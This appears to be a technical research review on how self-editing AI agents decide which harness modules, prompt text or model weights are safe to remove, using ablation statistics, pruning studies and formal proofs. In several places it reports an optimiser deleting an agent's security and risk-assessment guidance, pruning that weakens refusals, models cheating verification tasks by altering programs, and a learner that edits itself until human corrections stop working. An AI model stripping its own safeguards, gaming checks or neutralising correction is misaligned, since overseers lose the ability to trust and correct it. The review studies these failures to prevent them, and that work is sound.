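SHARP deleted two OpenHands modules that concern security. One supplies the agent's security policy, and the other tells the agent to assess the risks of its actions. The risk-assessment module was among the first six that SHARP removed, and the security-policy module was among the first 18. The version that scored 35.00% had neither module.

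On the development tasks, OpenHands scored 66% without the risk-assessment guidance and 62% without the security guidance, both slightly above the reference score. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support keeping either module under SHARP.

GAIA scores only the final answer, so it could not have measured what these modules are meant to do. In one task, the agent has to read a library's inventory and count the books by a certain author that are not on the shelves. It would get full credit for the right number even if it ran a malicious script along the way, and it might fail the task if its security guidance made it refuse to run the script. In the terms of the earlier definition, *S* contained correct answers and token use, but not security. Gao and colleagues claim only that parts of a harness can be redundant for the tasks used to evaluate it, but an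 agent that applied their method to itself with only those tasks would still delete its security guidance.

One remedy is to count the specific error that a part is meant to prevent. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) did this for an agent working through 241 simulated science tasks. Before the ablation, the paper used records from earlier development to define a target error for each group of components. It then counted the tasks in which each error occurred.

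| Component removed | Tasks with the error, whole agent | Tasks with the error, component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Library of skills | 4 | 28 |
| Checks before each action | 0 | 30 |
| Memory within a task | 14 | 48 |

Each version ran only once, but the differences are large. Some of the damage from removing the action checks can also be traced directly. Without the checks, 16 more tasks ended in a fatal error, and in 12 of these the fatal step was an action the checks would have flagged. An agent could count leaked passwords or dangerous commands in the same way, as long as some of its tasks give it a chance to make those mistakes.

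Measurements other than the score can also reveal ordinary damage. When Wang and colleagues removed planning from their harness, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on clinical calculations hardly changed. But the number of runs that ended without the required output rose from 24 to 47 out of 96, and the number that timed out doubled.

Even a well-resourced developer can choose too narrow a set of tests. In April 2026, Anthropic added a limit on the length of Claude's messages to the prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, after weeks of internal testing had found no regressions (InfoQ, 2026). When users complained about Claude Code's quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of ablations, found that the limit lowered quality by 3%, and removed it. The earlier tests missed this drop even though the prompt applied to every task, so a part that matters only in rare cases would be much harder to assess.

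### How many tasks a rare part needs

Suppose the agent needs a part in 1 task out of 1,000. The chance that a random set of 50 tasks includes at least one that needs it is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. In the other 95% of cases the ablation tells the agent nothing about the part, however carefully it compares the results. Running the same 50 tasks three times helps little, because the interrupted write or the unusual file still has to occur in one of them.

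To have a 95% chance of including at least one such task, the agent needs *n* tasks, where

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

or about 3,000. OpenHands used nearly 800,000 tokens per GAIA validation task with all its modules, so 3,000 tasks would take about 2.4 billion tokens for each version.

One such task is still not enough for SHARP, which requires at least three losses. The table below gives the chances for a 50-task test. It assumes that the agent, without the part, always fails tasks that need it, and that nothing else differs between the two runs.

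| How often the agent needs the part | Chance that the test includes a task that needs it | Chance that SHARP protects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 10 | 99% | 89% |
| 1 task in 50 | 64% | 8% |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 5% | 0.002% |

Even under these ideal conditions, SHARP would usually fail to protect a part that prevents failure in 1 task out of 50.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from real runs. In the harnesses they studied, summarization ran in only 2% to 5% of cases, so switching it off could change the result in at most 2% to 5%. If it runs in a fraction *p* of *n* paired runs, the expected effect is at most

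√(*n* × *p* / (1 − *p*))

standard errors. With 69 pairs and *p* = 0.02 this is 1.19, well short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. With 96 pairs and *p* = 0.05 it is 2.25, but only if every use of summarization turned a failure into a success.

The same arithmetic shows how much an agent can conclude from a clean test. Suppose it runs *n* tasks and finds none that the whole agent passes and the smaller agent fails. If the removal really causes a failure in a fraction *q* of tasks, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

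*q* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 50 clean tasks, the removal could still be causing failures in up to 6% of tasks. An agent that accepts failures in at most 1% of tasks needs 300 clean tasks before deleting the part. The same formula applies to the agent with the thirty-line restore block. If its logs show no interrupted write in 3,000 tasks, and an interruption would have been logged, interruptions could still occur in up to 1 in 1,000 tasks. For an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day, that could mean a damaged file every day.

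These bounds also assume that future tasks resemble the tested ones. An agent that moves to a computer with a faulty disk can't rely on results from 3,000 tasks run on a computer with a working disk.

It is usually more efficient to create the rare event than to wait for it. Wang and colleagues limited each request to 65,536 tokens so that their agent would have to summarize. Without summarization, 67 of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's 72 browser runs exceeded the limit, and its average score fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. An agent can similarly test its restore block by stopping a write halfway through in each of 50 tasks, using copies of its files. This will show whether the block saves files that the agent would otherwise lose, but the agent has to estimate separately how often writes fail in normal use.

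## Removing parts of a trained neural network

The restore block has a name, a first and last line, and perhaps a comment. The language model that runs the agent consists of billions of numbers with none of these. An agent that can edit those numbers, like the one in Fan and colleagues' session, can still look for parts to delete. Researchers call this pruning and have studied it for years because smaller models cost less to run. Early results suggested that large parts of these networks were unused, but later tests found that many of those parts did affect what the networks could do.

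### How researchers score parts for removal

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. A layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it:

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *f*ₗ(*x*ₗ)

Layer *l* takes in a list of numbers, *x*ₗ, and adds *f*ₗ(*x*ₗ) to it. To delete the layer, researchers pass *x*ₗ straight to the next one. This should do little harm if the layer adds little, so most scores for choosing which layers to delete measure how much a layer changes its input. ShortGPT, a common pruning method, scores each layer as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its input and output, and deletes the lowest-scoring layers first. A layer whose output points in almost the same direction as its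 input, with an average similarity of 0.95, scores 0.05.

The simplest way to remove individual weights is to delete those closest to zero. Wanda, another method, also uses the size of each weight's inputs on a sample of text. Researchers often score attention heads by ablating them one at a time and measuring the effect on the output.

A part with a low score can still have a function. The scores are averages, so a layer that matters for only one word in a thousand can score low. A small addition can also have a large effect if later layers respond strongly to it.

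The ranking of layers can depend on the sample text. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) ranked the layers of Qwen3-8B with ShortGPT's score. The three most removable layers were 20, 17 and 21 on books, but 2, 3 and 1 on competition mathematics. Layers 3 and 1 were not among the ten most removable on books. The ranking for Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed between the two. An agent should therefore score its layers on text from its own work, although the sample may still miss rare needs.

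Some parts of a network are idle but could be useful. In BLOOM, an older family of open models, some attention heads attend almost entirely to the first token. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) reset such heads and retrained them, and 98.7% recovered. Deleting them would have done the model little harm at the time, but it would have removed capacity that retraining could restore.

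### When later parts compensate

Ablation can understate a part's importance because other parts can partly compensate for its loss, though it seems more direct than a similarity score. Kevin Wang and colleagues found an early example in 2022 in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled those heads, others that had done little before began to copy the name. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, caused this.

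In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behavior in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next word, and by how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though it should be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

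Later parts of the network compensated for the ablated layer. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly contributes 10 points to the score would lower the score by only about 3.

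Later studies have confirmed the effect but differ on its cause. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed part of it to how networks rescale their internal values and part to a few neurons that normally oppose earlier heads. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) found self-repair in small Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models.

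In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that no backup switches on at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They weakened the core's signal in steps, from λ = 1 (intact) through λ = 0 (no signal) to λ = −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and measured what other units contributed to the right answer. The contribution of a unit *r* was close to a straight line:

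*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Suppose a unit has own = 1 and γ = −2. In the intact model it contributes 1 − 2 = −1, which counts against the right answer. Without the core's signal it contributes +1. An ablation would make it look like a backup that had just started working, even though the same rule determines its output in both cases.

Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the core in this way. The lines also predicted results at intermediate values of λ that the researchers had not used to fit them. A backup that started only after a certain loss would instead stay flat and then jump. The evidence is good for this task, but the task requires only a single true-or-false answer, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether longer answers behave the same way.

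Their explanation implies that a unit that opposes the right answer may start to support it if the agent removes or damages the core. An agent that edits its own weights could therefore mistake the unit for one that is safe to delete, especially since deleting it may raise the agent's score. Deleting the core first and then the unit that compensated for it resembles PaperQA2's loss of both of its ways to gather evidence.

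*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup parts by removing the main components first, then measuring how much more damage it does to remove the others than it did before. An agent that retests its remaining parts after each deletion would do much the same. It would also need to retest after any training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair around one GPT-2 attention head grew steadily during fine-tuning, then changed abruptly.

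### Layers that matter for reasoning

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted blocks of consecutive layers from trained language models. They chose blocks that barely changed the direction of their input, then briefly retrained the model on ordinary web text to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap. Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, until about half their layers were gone. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Beyond these limits, accuracy fell sharply to the 25% expected from guessing.

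The same paper contains evidence that the deleted layers mattered. Errors in predicting the next word increased with every layer removed. Llama 2 70B also got worse at GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, after any amount of pruning. But its MMLU score stayed fairly steady under moderate pruning, even when it had to write out its reasoning before answering. Gromov and colleagues took this as initial evidence that the deep layers help with harder computations rather than with producing long answers as such.

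Reasoning models, which write thousands of words before they answer, proved more fragile. Wang, Lyu and their colleagues removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and one or two from s1.1-7B, another reasoning model. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined slowly, but its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, fell to near zero when 10% of its layers were removed. The damage varied with the pruning method. Averaged over three methods, and with 8,192 tokens to think, the model solved 45% of the AIME24 problems without one layer and 15% without two. With one layer missing and only 512 tokens, it still solved 35%, so extra thinking did not make up for the loss of the second layer.

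The pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. One problem asks for the smallest prime *p* whose square divides *n*⁴ + 1 for some *n*, then for the smallest *m* for which *p*² divides *m*⁴ + 1. With one layer removed, s1.1-7B correctly found *p* = 17, then repeated the same sentence about divisibility until it ran out of space, without finding *m* = 110. Removing the layer raised the share of its AIME24 answers with such loops from 30% to 83%.

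Looping accounts for only part of the loss. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed layers one at a time from three ordinary language models. Summarization stayed mostly stable, but mathematics and programming scores dropped sharply when particular layers were removed, and these layers differed between models. Some of the pruned models still wrote fluently but made mistakes such as 32 × 6 = 364 or closing a square bracket with a round one. To test arithmetic without requiring a long answer, the researchers asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only the first token of the reply. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy even on these questions.

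Deleting scattered weights may do less harm to reasoning than deleting whole layers. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) claims that models keep their accuracy if the method for choosing which weights to delete takes their own reasoning into account. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes weight-pruned models that reach the correct answer and then fail to stop. A test that counts only completed answers would record this failure to stop as a loss of reasoning.

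Better scoring of layers may also help. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) accounts for how layers depend on each other when scoring them, and preserves reasoning better than earlier layer-pruning methods. But its reasoning tests include multiple-choice questions, on which layer pruning had already looked safest.

### What retraining restores

Researchers usually retrain a model after pruning it, which reliably restores fluent text. When Gromov and colleagues retrained their pruned models, next-word prediction returned to near its original level, even in models whose MMLU scores had already collapsed.

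Retraining also removes visible symptoms of damage. After Wang, Lyu and their colleagues retrained the pruned reasoning models, word-for-word loops almost disappeared. On the problem about primes, the retrained s1.1-7B no longer repeated itself, but it chose 11 instead of 17 and answered 5. The retrained versions of this model checked their work and backtracked about as often as the original, but they solved fewer problems, and the gap widened as they were allowed to reason for longer. An agent that judged its recovery by how its reasoning looked could easily overestimate how much it had recovered.

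Shrestha and colleagues tested recovery under favorable conditions. They retrained all the weights of the pruned model on the unpruned model's solutions to GSM8K training problems.

| Model | GSM8K score before pruning | After pruning | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | Not reported | 11.3% |

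After a quarter of its layers were removed and it was retrained on broader data, Llama regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write an answer. An agent that checked its repair only with multiple-choice tests would therefore overestimate how much of its ability it had recovered.

Much more training helps, but it takes a lot of compute. Minitron is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost half its layers and then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it further, it still reached only about half of the original model's GSM8K score. Minitron's developers report stronger results after several more stages of training on mathematics, code and instructions. The experiments therefore show that modest retraining doesn't repair the loss, but not that the loss is permanent.

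Solutions written by the unpruned model worked better for retraining the pruned model than the answers supplied with standard datasets. For one pruned Llama model, they raised the share of multiple-choice performance it kept by 25.9 percentage points. An agent that repairs itself this way must keep its old version after the deletion to use as a teacher.

### Pruning and safety training

Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests. According to *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment* (Wei et al., 2024) and other studies found that removing as little as 3% of a model's weights can compromise its safety. The 2025 paper's method protects the parts that matter for refusals while pruning the rest. On three open models, it gave refusal rates up to 50% higher than ordinary pruning with the same amount of computation.

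Pruning doesn't always weaken refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing weights associated with harmful output made refusals more common in models with safety training and less common in models without it. The effect therefore depends on which weights are removed and how the model was trained, so the number of weights removed is a poor guide to the risk.

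Ordinary quality measures can miss changes in a model's behavior. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) cites earlier work in which pruning altered toxicity and bias but left perplexity, a standard measure of next-word prediction, unchanged. It also reports that compressing a model's input text can weaken refusals without changing the model's weights.

A coding agent that scores its weights on ordinary tasks will seldom see a request it should refuse. The weights behind its refusals can then look unused, like the security guidance that SHARP deleted from OpenHands. To protect those weights, the agent has to include refusals in its specification and test them separately. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes searching replies for refusal phrases as a common method. This test could count a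 reply as a refusal when it starts with a refusal and then complies.

### From pruned models to self-editing agents

Language-model agents already prune other models. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), an agent chooses which layers to prune and then receives the change in perplexity. If perplexity rises by more than 15% in a round, the system restores the previous version. Smaller increases can still accumulate, and ten rounds of 14% would multiply perplexity by 3.7. A single measure can also hide the loss of a particular ability, as the quiz and reasoning results show.

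*AutoPruner* (2026) tests a pruned model on the tasks it is meant to perform. Its agent proposes which layers to delete from a model that controls robots and how to retrain it. A separate program checks the proposal, runs the pruned model and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. But the model passes if its measured rate reaches the target, even if the lower end of the interval is below the target, so a model whose true success rate is too low could pass by chance.

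Some of the evidence should carry over to an agent that edits its own weights. Self-repair appears in several model families, and the agent's work involves long reasoning, code and exact syntax, which pruning harmed most in tests. The percentages are less likely to carry over. The layer and self-repair experiments used models with at most 70 billion weights, and Gromov and colleagues found that larger, deeper models tolerated more pruning. Researchers also often accept some loss in exchange for a smaller model. They may count keeping 90% of the original performance as a success, but that would fail a specification that allows a drop of only 1%.

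An agent that prunes itself may use the damaged model to read the test results and choose the next deletion. These experiments avoid this problem, because when one model prunes another, a mistake leaves the first model's judgment intact. If the agent has lost two layers, as Qwen3-8B did, it may still remember what pruning is and write fluently about it, but fail at the long comparison needed to notice that its reasoning has got worse.

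## Proving that a removal is safe

A proof that a removal is safe can cover every situation the agent will meet, whereas tests can cover only some of them. An agent that has damaged its own model may also misread its test results, but a small, separate program can check a proof line by line, so the check doesn't depend on how well the agent was reasoning when it wrote the proof. However, a proof applies to a description of the agent and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong or incomplete.

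### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the theoretical program that gave the Darwin Gödel Machine its name. Its initial software has two parts, one that interacts with the environment and one that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime, taking into account the resources used by computation.

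The search produces pairs, each made up of a program that would rewrite the machine and a proof about that program. The machine runs the rewriting program only if the proof establishes that

expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing with the current software

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the current software might find later, so the inequality holds only if starting the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite that passes this test globally optimal.

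The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose one axiom is that every write to disk finishes. The machine could then prove that its thirty-line restore block only wastes time, remove it, and lose a file the next time the power fails during a write. The result also depends on the utility function. If the function counts only completed tasks and running time, the machine can prove that it should stop blanking out passwords in its logs.

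Schmidhuber also gives a version with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine changes itself as soon as it proves that the change won't make things worse. This is closer to the question of whether a part is safe to remove. But it lets the machine delete a safeguard that its utility function ignores, even if the deletion gains nothing.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because the search can take too long. The initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. Schmidhuber shows that this slows the search only by a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If the right program is 20 instructions long and there are 10 possible instructions, the factor is about 10²⁰. A computer that runs a billion steps per second would need over 3,000 years for each step that the right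 program takes.

### Why a removal can be easier to prove

An agent can prove that a removal is safe if it can prove that the old and new versions would do the same thing in every situation. This requires axioms about its code and hardware, but none about how often disks fail or what users will ask for, because the environment receives the same actions either way. To prove that a new strategy is an improvement, by contrast, the agent has to predict how its environment will respond to new behavior.

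Here is an example from a harness that keeps saved copies of files in a list. The number −1 means that no copy exists.

```
def restore(copies, i):
    if i < 0:                  # check A
        return None
    return fetch(copies, i)

def fetch(copies, i):
    if i < 0:                  # check B
        return None
    return copies[i]
```

Suppose `restore` is the only function that calls `fetch`, and `i` is always an integer. The agent wants to remove check B, and the proof has three steps:

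1. If `i` is negative, `restore` returns nothing at check A, so `fetch` never runs and its contents don't matter.
2. If `i` is zero or more, `restore` passes it on unchanged. Check B does nothing, and both versions go on to look up `copies[i]`.
3. Every integer is either negative or not, so `restore` gives the same result with and without check B.

This method covers infinitely many inputs without using any logs. It would not justify deleting the restore block, because the versions with and without it behave differently after an interrupted write. The agent would have to prove that interruptions never happen, and if they do happen, a sound system with true axioms can't prove that they don't.

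### When a proof stops being valid

In the original code, check A is redundant too. If the agent removed it and kept check B, `fetch` would return nothing for a negative number, and `restore` would pass that on. The agent can therefore write two correct proofs, one for removing each check, but it can't safely remove both checks.

If the agent removes both checks, a request for copy −1 reaches the last line. In Python, `copies[-1]` means the last item in the list, so the harness restores the most recently saved copy, which may belong to another file. Python reports no error unless the list is empty. An agent could make this mistake by removing check B today, storing a note that check A is also redundant, and acting on the note a month later, even though check A was redundant only while check B was in place.

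The agent can avoid this by proving that each removal is safe in its current version. It can also write down what the first proof relied on. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, a programmer can state that `fetch` requires `i` to be zero or more. Dafny then has to prove this at every call to `fetch`. If the agent later removes check A, or adds a new function that calls `fetch` with −1, the program fails verification. The requirement replaces check B and uses no running time.

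### Comparing a program before and after

Compiler developers face a similar problem, since an optimizer makes many small removals and any of them could be wrong. Proving that the optimizer is correct for all programs is a huge task. Translation validation avoids that proof by checking each output against its input.

The checking tool turns both versions into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to look for an input on which they differ. With check A in place, removing check B could matter only for a number that passes check A and triggers check B. That number would have to be both at least zero and below zero, which is impossible, so the tool accepts the removal. If check A is already gone, the solver can return −1, which shows the agent what would go wrong. If the solver runs out of time, the agent should keep the check.

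Loops are harder to check because they can run any number of times. Alive2 checks optimizations in LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang. It unrolls each loop a limited number of times, so it can miss a difference between the original and optimized code that appears only in later iterations. A tool can cover every iteration if someone supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats.

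These tools check a removal against the language's rules. If those rules allow a compiler to delete an overflow check or the code that clears a password, the tools will accept the deletion.

A harness also calls a language model, and no practical formula describes what the model will return. The tool can treat the model as an unknown function that gives the same reply to the same text, which is enough to compare two versions that send identical prompts. But if the agent removes a sentence from a prompt, the function receives a different input, and the tool can conclude nothing about the reply. Equivalence proofs therefore work much better for removing ordinary code than for removing instructions.

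### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem generalizes the undecidability of the halting problem. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property.

The safety of a removal is undecidable in the same sense. For any program *Q* and input *x*, consider a program with three lines:

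1. Read a number *n*.
2. If *Q* stops on *x* within *n* steps, print "stopped".
3. Print "done".

Removing line 2 leaves the output unchanged for every *n* only if *Q* never stops on *x*. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a removal changes the output would therefore solve the halting problem, even though this program itself always finishes.

Rice's theorem still allows proofs of particular cases, like the one about check B, and an agent can keep any part it can't prove safe to remove. The theorem covers all programs, however they are written, but an agent can write its own code in a way that makes proofs easier.

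In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that an algorithm can certify one fixed, finite system as safe, although this may take an impractical amount of computation. But he argues that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing. If he is right, no algorithm can certify lasting safety for an agent that keeps modifying itself.

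His main theorem about self-modification is about a rule that turns each version of a system into the next. The next version must depend only on what the current one computes, and the rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these and one further technical condition, no algorithm can decide for every program whether applying the rule changes it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. This follows from Rice's theorem.

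He then concludes that no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. His own example contradicts this. There, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule produces a next version that can answer only when the input is 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe, which he assumes is already known.

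The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that installs a change only with a valid proof, from true axioms, that the change is safe. A safe version of that agent never has an unsafe successor, although the agent's behavior may keep changing. The next version of a real self-editing agent also depends on more than what the current version computes. For example, an agent with check B and an agent without it may behave identically, but only the first can propose deleting check B.

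Another of his theorems is that any verifier can wrongly approve a system that behaves well on the inputs the verifier checks and badly on others. This is a fair account of the limits of testing, because he defines a verifier as something that observes a system's behavior on a finite set of inputs. That definition doesn't cover a verifier that reads the code. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes must inspect a limited sample of behavior, but the three-step proof above is finite and covers every integer.

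He also argues that whatever supervises a general AI system must be just as general, and so just as hard to verify. A proof checker is an exception, because the agent does the hard work of finding the proof and the checker only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones. He lists this arrangement, known as proof-carrying code, among the ways to contain an AI system, all of which he regards as sacrifices. Here the agent gives up the changes it can't prove safe, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than giving up all change.

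### Trusting a successor that also reasons by proof

Some removals leave behind an agent that will make its own decisions by proof. Suppose an agent deletes a part of itself only if PA proves the deletion safe, and its next version will follow the same rule. Before creating that version, the agent would like to prove that it won't delete anything important. For each deletion *d*, it needs to know:

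if PA proves that *d* is safe, then *d* is safe

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the statement "if PA proves this deletion safe, then it is safe" only for deletions that PA also proves safe. If PA proved the statement for every deletion, it would prove every deletion safe, including the harmful ones. So although an agent that relies on PA seems entitled to accept the statement in general, it can't approve all of a successor's deletions in advance just because both use the same formal system. It can still verify individual deletions itself.

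Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents", whose properties repeat from one version to the next. One way around it is to give the successor a weaker system. An agent that uses PA plus the axiom "everything PA proves is true" can trust a successor that uses only PA, but that successor can trust only something weaker still. An agent that starts with 20 such layers can approve a chain of 20 successors, and the chain then has to end.

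The obstacle matters less for removals than for redesigns. If the agent proves that its next version would approve exactly the same deletions as its current one, it doesn't have to prove that those approvals are correct. The new version is then at least as safe as the old one, which is all the definition of a safe removal requires. Any mistakes in the agent's current rule will remain.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he didn't show that agents that reason this way would preserve their properties. Their most developed theorem gives conditions under which an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent doesn't need to know which action it will choose later, only that it will choose by the same rule. This matters because an agent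 that could predict its successor's every decision would have little use for a successor.

The theorem requires that each self-modification change the agent's response to only one observation and trigger no further modifications. Deleting the restore block would change the response to every kind of interrupted write, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later choice before working out what that choice is, and the estimate must not be too low. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

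They hope to relax these conditions with logical induction, a 2016 theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements. One difficulty is that their agents choose actions by consulting their earliest beliefs, which can be almost arbitrary under logical induction. They expect even the improved results to be "woefully unrealistic", so for now this work clarifies what trust in a successor would require but doesn't give an agent a test it can run.

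### When something else reads the code

Two programs that give the same output for every input can still have different effects if something reads their source code. The chicken clause is an extreme case because the agent's proof search reads the agent's own code.

Language-model agents that edit themselves also read their own code as input. With check B in place, an agent that reads `fetch` before writing a new feature can tell that negative numbers sometimes occur. Without the check, it might write a new function that passes −1 straight to `fetch`. Removing the check is therefore safe for every existing input but can change what the agent writes in the next editing round. A written requirement that `i` be zero or more would preserve the information as well as the protection.

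If the definition of equivalence counts the source code as an input, no removal passes, because every removal changes the code. The agent then has to prove something weaker, such as that every later version will satisfy the specification whatever the editing step proposes. A fixed check on each new version can guarantee this, as long as the agent can't edit the check.

Other agents may also read the code. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on how the agent behaves, and they consider it unfair to punish an agent for how it thinks or what language it is written in. They need some assumption like this because an environment could otherwise punish any agent that leaves itself unchanged. But partners that cooperate only with an exact copy of their own program violate the assumption.

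Equivalence can also fail over time. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying agent must remain able to learn from correction, and that tests of current behavior can miss the loss of this ability. They describe a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits its learning rule until the corrections have almost no effect, while still doing its tasks well. Their evidence is a theoretical argument and a small synthetic study, so it doesn't show how often deployed agents lose this ability.

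A proof that an agent behaves the same after a removal has to compare the two versions over whole histories, including users' corrections and what the agent does after them. For example, if the agent deletes the routine that turns corrections into stored rules, its answer to any single request may be unchanged, and the difference appears only after a user corrects it.

### Contracts around a language model

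Proving anything about the weights of a large language model is impractical, so current systems prove things about the code around the model. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for self-evolving agents. A language model called the planner writes an agent as a Dafny program. The planner must wrap each of the program's model calls in a contract that states what the output must satisfy.

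When the agent calls the model, the wrapper checks the output against the contract. If the output fails, the wrapper sends the model the conditions that the output failed and calls it again, for up to five attempts in total. If every attempt fails, the wrapper runs a fallback, which is simple code that Dafny has already proved will satisfy the contract.

One of their agents adds annotations to a program to help Dafny verify it. Models sometimes cheat at this task by changing the program itself. The contract requires the result to be a valid program that is identical to the original apart from annotations, and the fallback returns the original. A harness could handle removals the same way, with a contract that specifies what the smaller version must satisfy and a fallback that keeps the current version.

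Banerjee and colleagues prove that each wrapped call satisfies its contract for every valid input and all possible model weights. Dafny then uses the contracts to prove that the whole program meets its specification. The guarantee would therefore hold even if an agent pruned its model so badly that it produced nonsense, but the agent would then always rely on its fallbacks and be nearly useless.

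The proofs assume that the ready-made functions available to the agent always finish, have no side effects and meet their contracts. They also assume that Dafny translates programs into Python correctly and that the axioms supplied by the user are true. Axioms are easy to get wrong. According to one in the main text, raising a number *x* ≤ 1 to a larger power never gives a larger result. This is true for numbers between 0 and 1, but (−2)² = 4 is larger than (−2)¹ = −2. The example that uses the axiom involves no negative numbers, so the error seems harmless there. In another program, a false axiom could let the verifier approve unsafe code.

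The full system never violated a specification on the test tasks. The table compares it with a version that wrote agents the same way but did not enforce the specifications.

| Task | Violations without enforcement | Score without enforcement | Score with enforcement | How often the fallback gave the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating programs, HumanEvalDafny | 5.1% | 84.8% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
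| Annotating programs, DafnyBench | 7.9% | 79.2% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| Customer service, retail | 10.3% | 49.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Customer service, airline | 25.5% | 44.7% | 52.6% | 21.6% |

If the proofs' assumptions hold, no violations can occur, so the experiments mainly test those assumptions. Banerjee and colleagues also claim that enforcing specifications leads to better agents, because the planner can't take shortcuts. The evidence for this is good on the annotation tasks but weak on customer service. After they set aside training tasks and examples, 38 airline tasks remained. The scores correspond to 20 successes with enforcement and 17 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

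The fallbacks solved about 5% of the customer-service tasks when used alone, so an airline customer whose request ends in a fallback will usually get no help. The specifications are also narrow. In customer service, they cover whether each action follows company policy, and the agent can obey every policy and still fail nearly half its tasks. They also don't limit running time or the number of model calls, so an agent could remove a part that keeps these low without breaking its specification.

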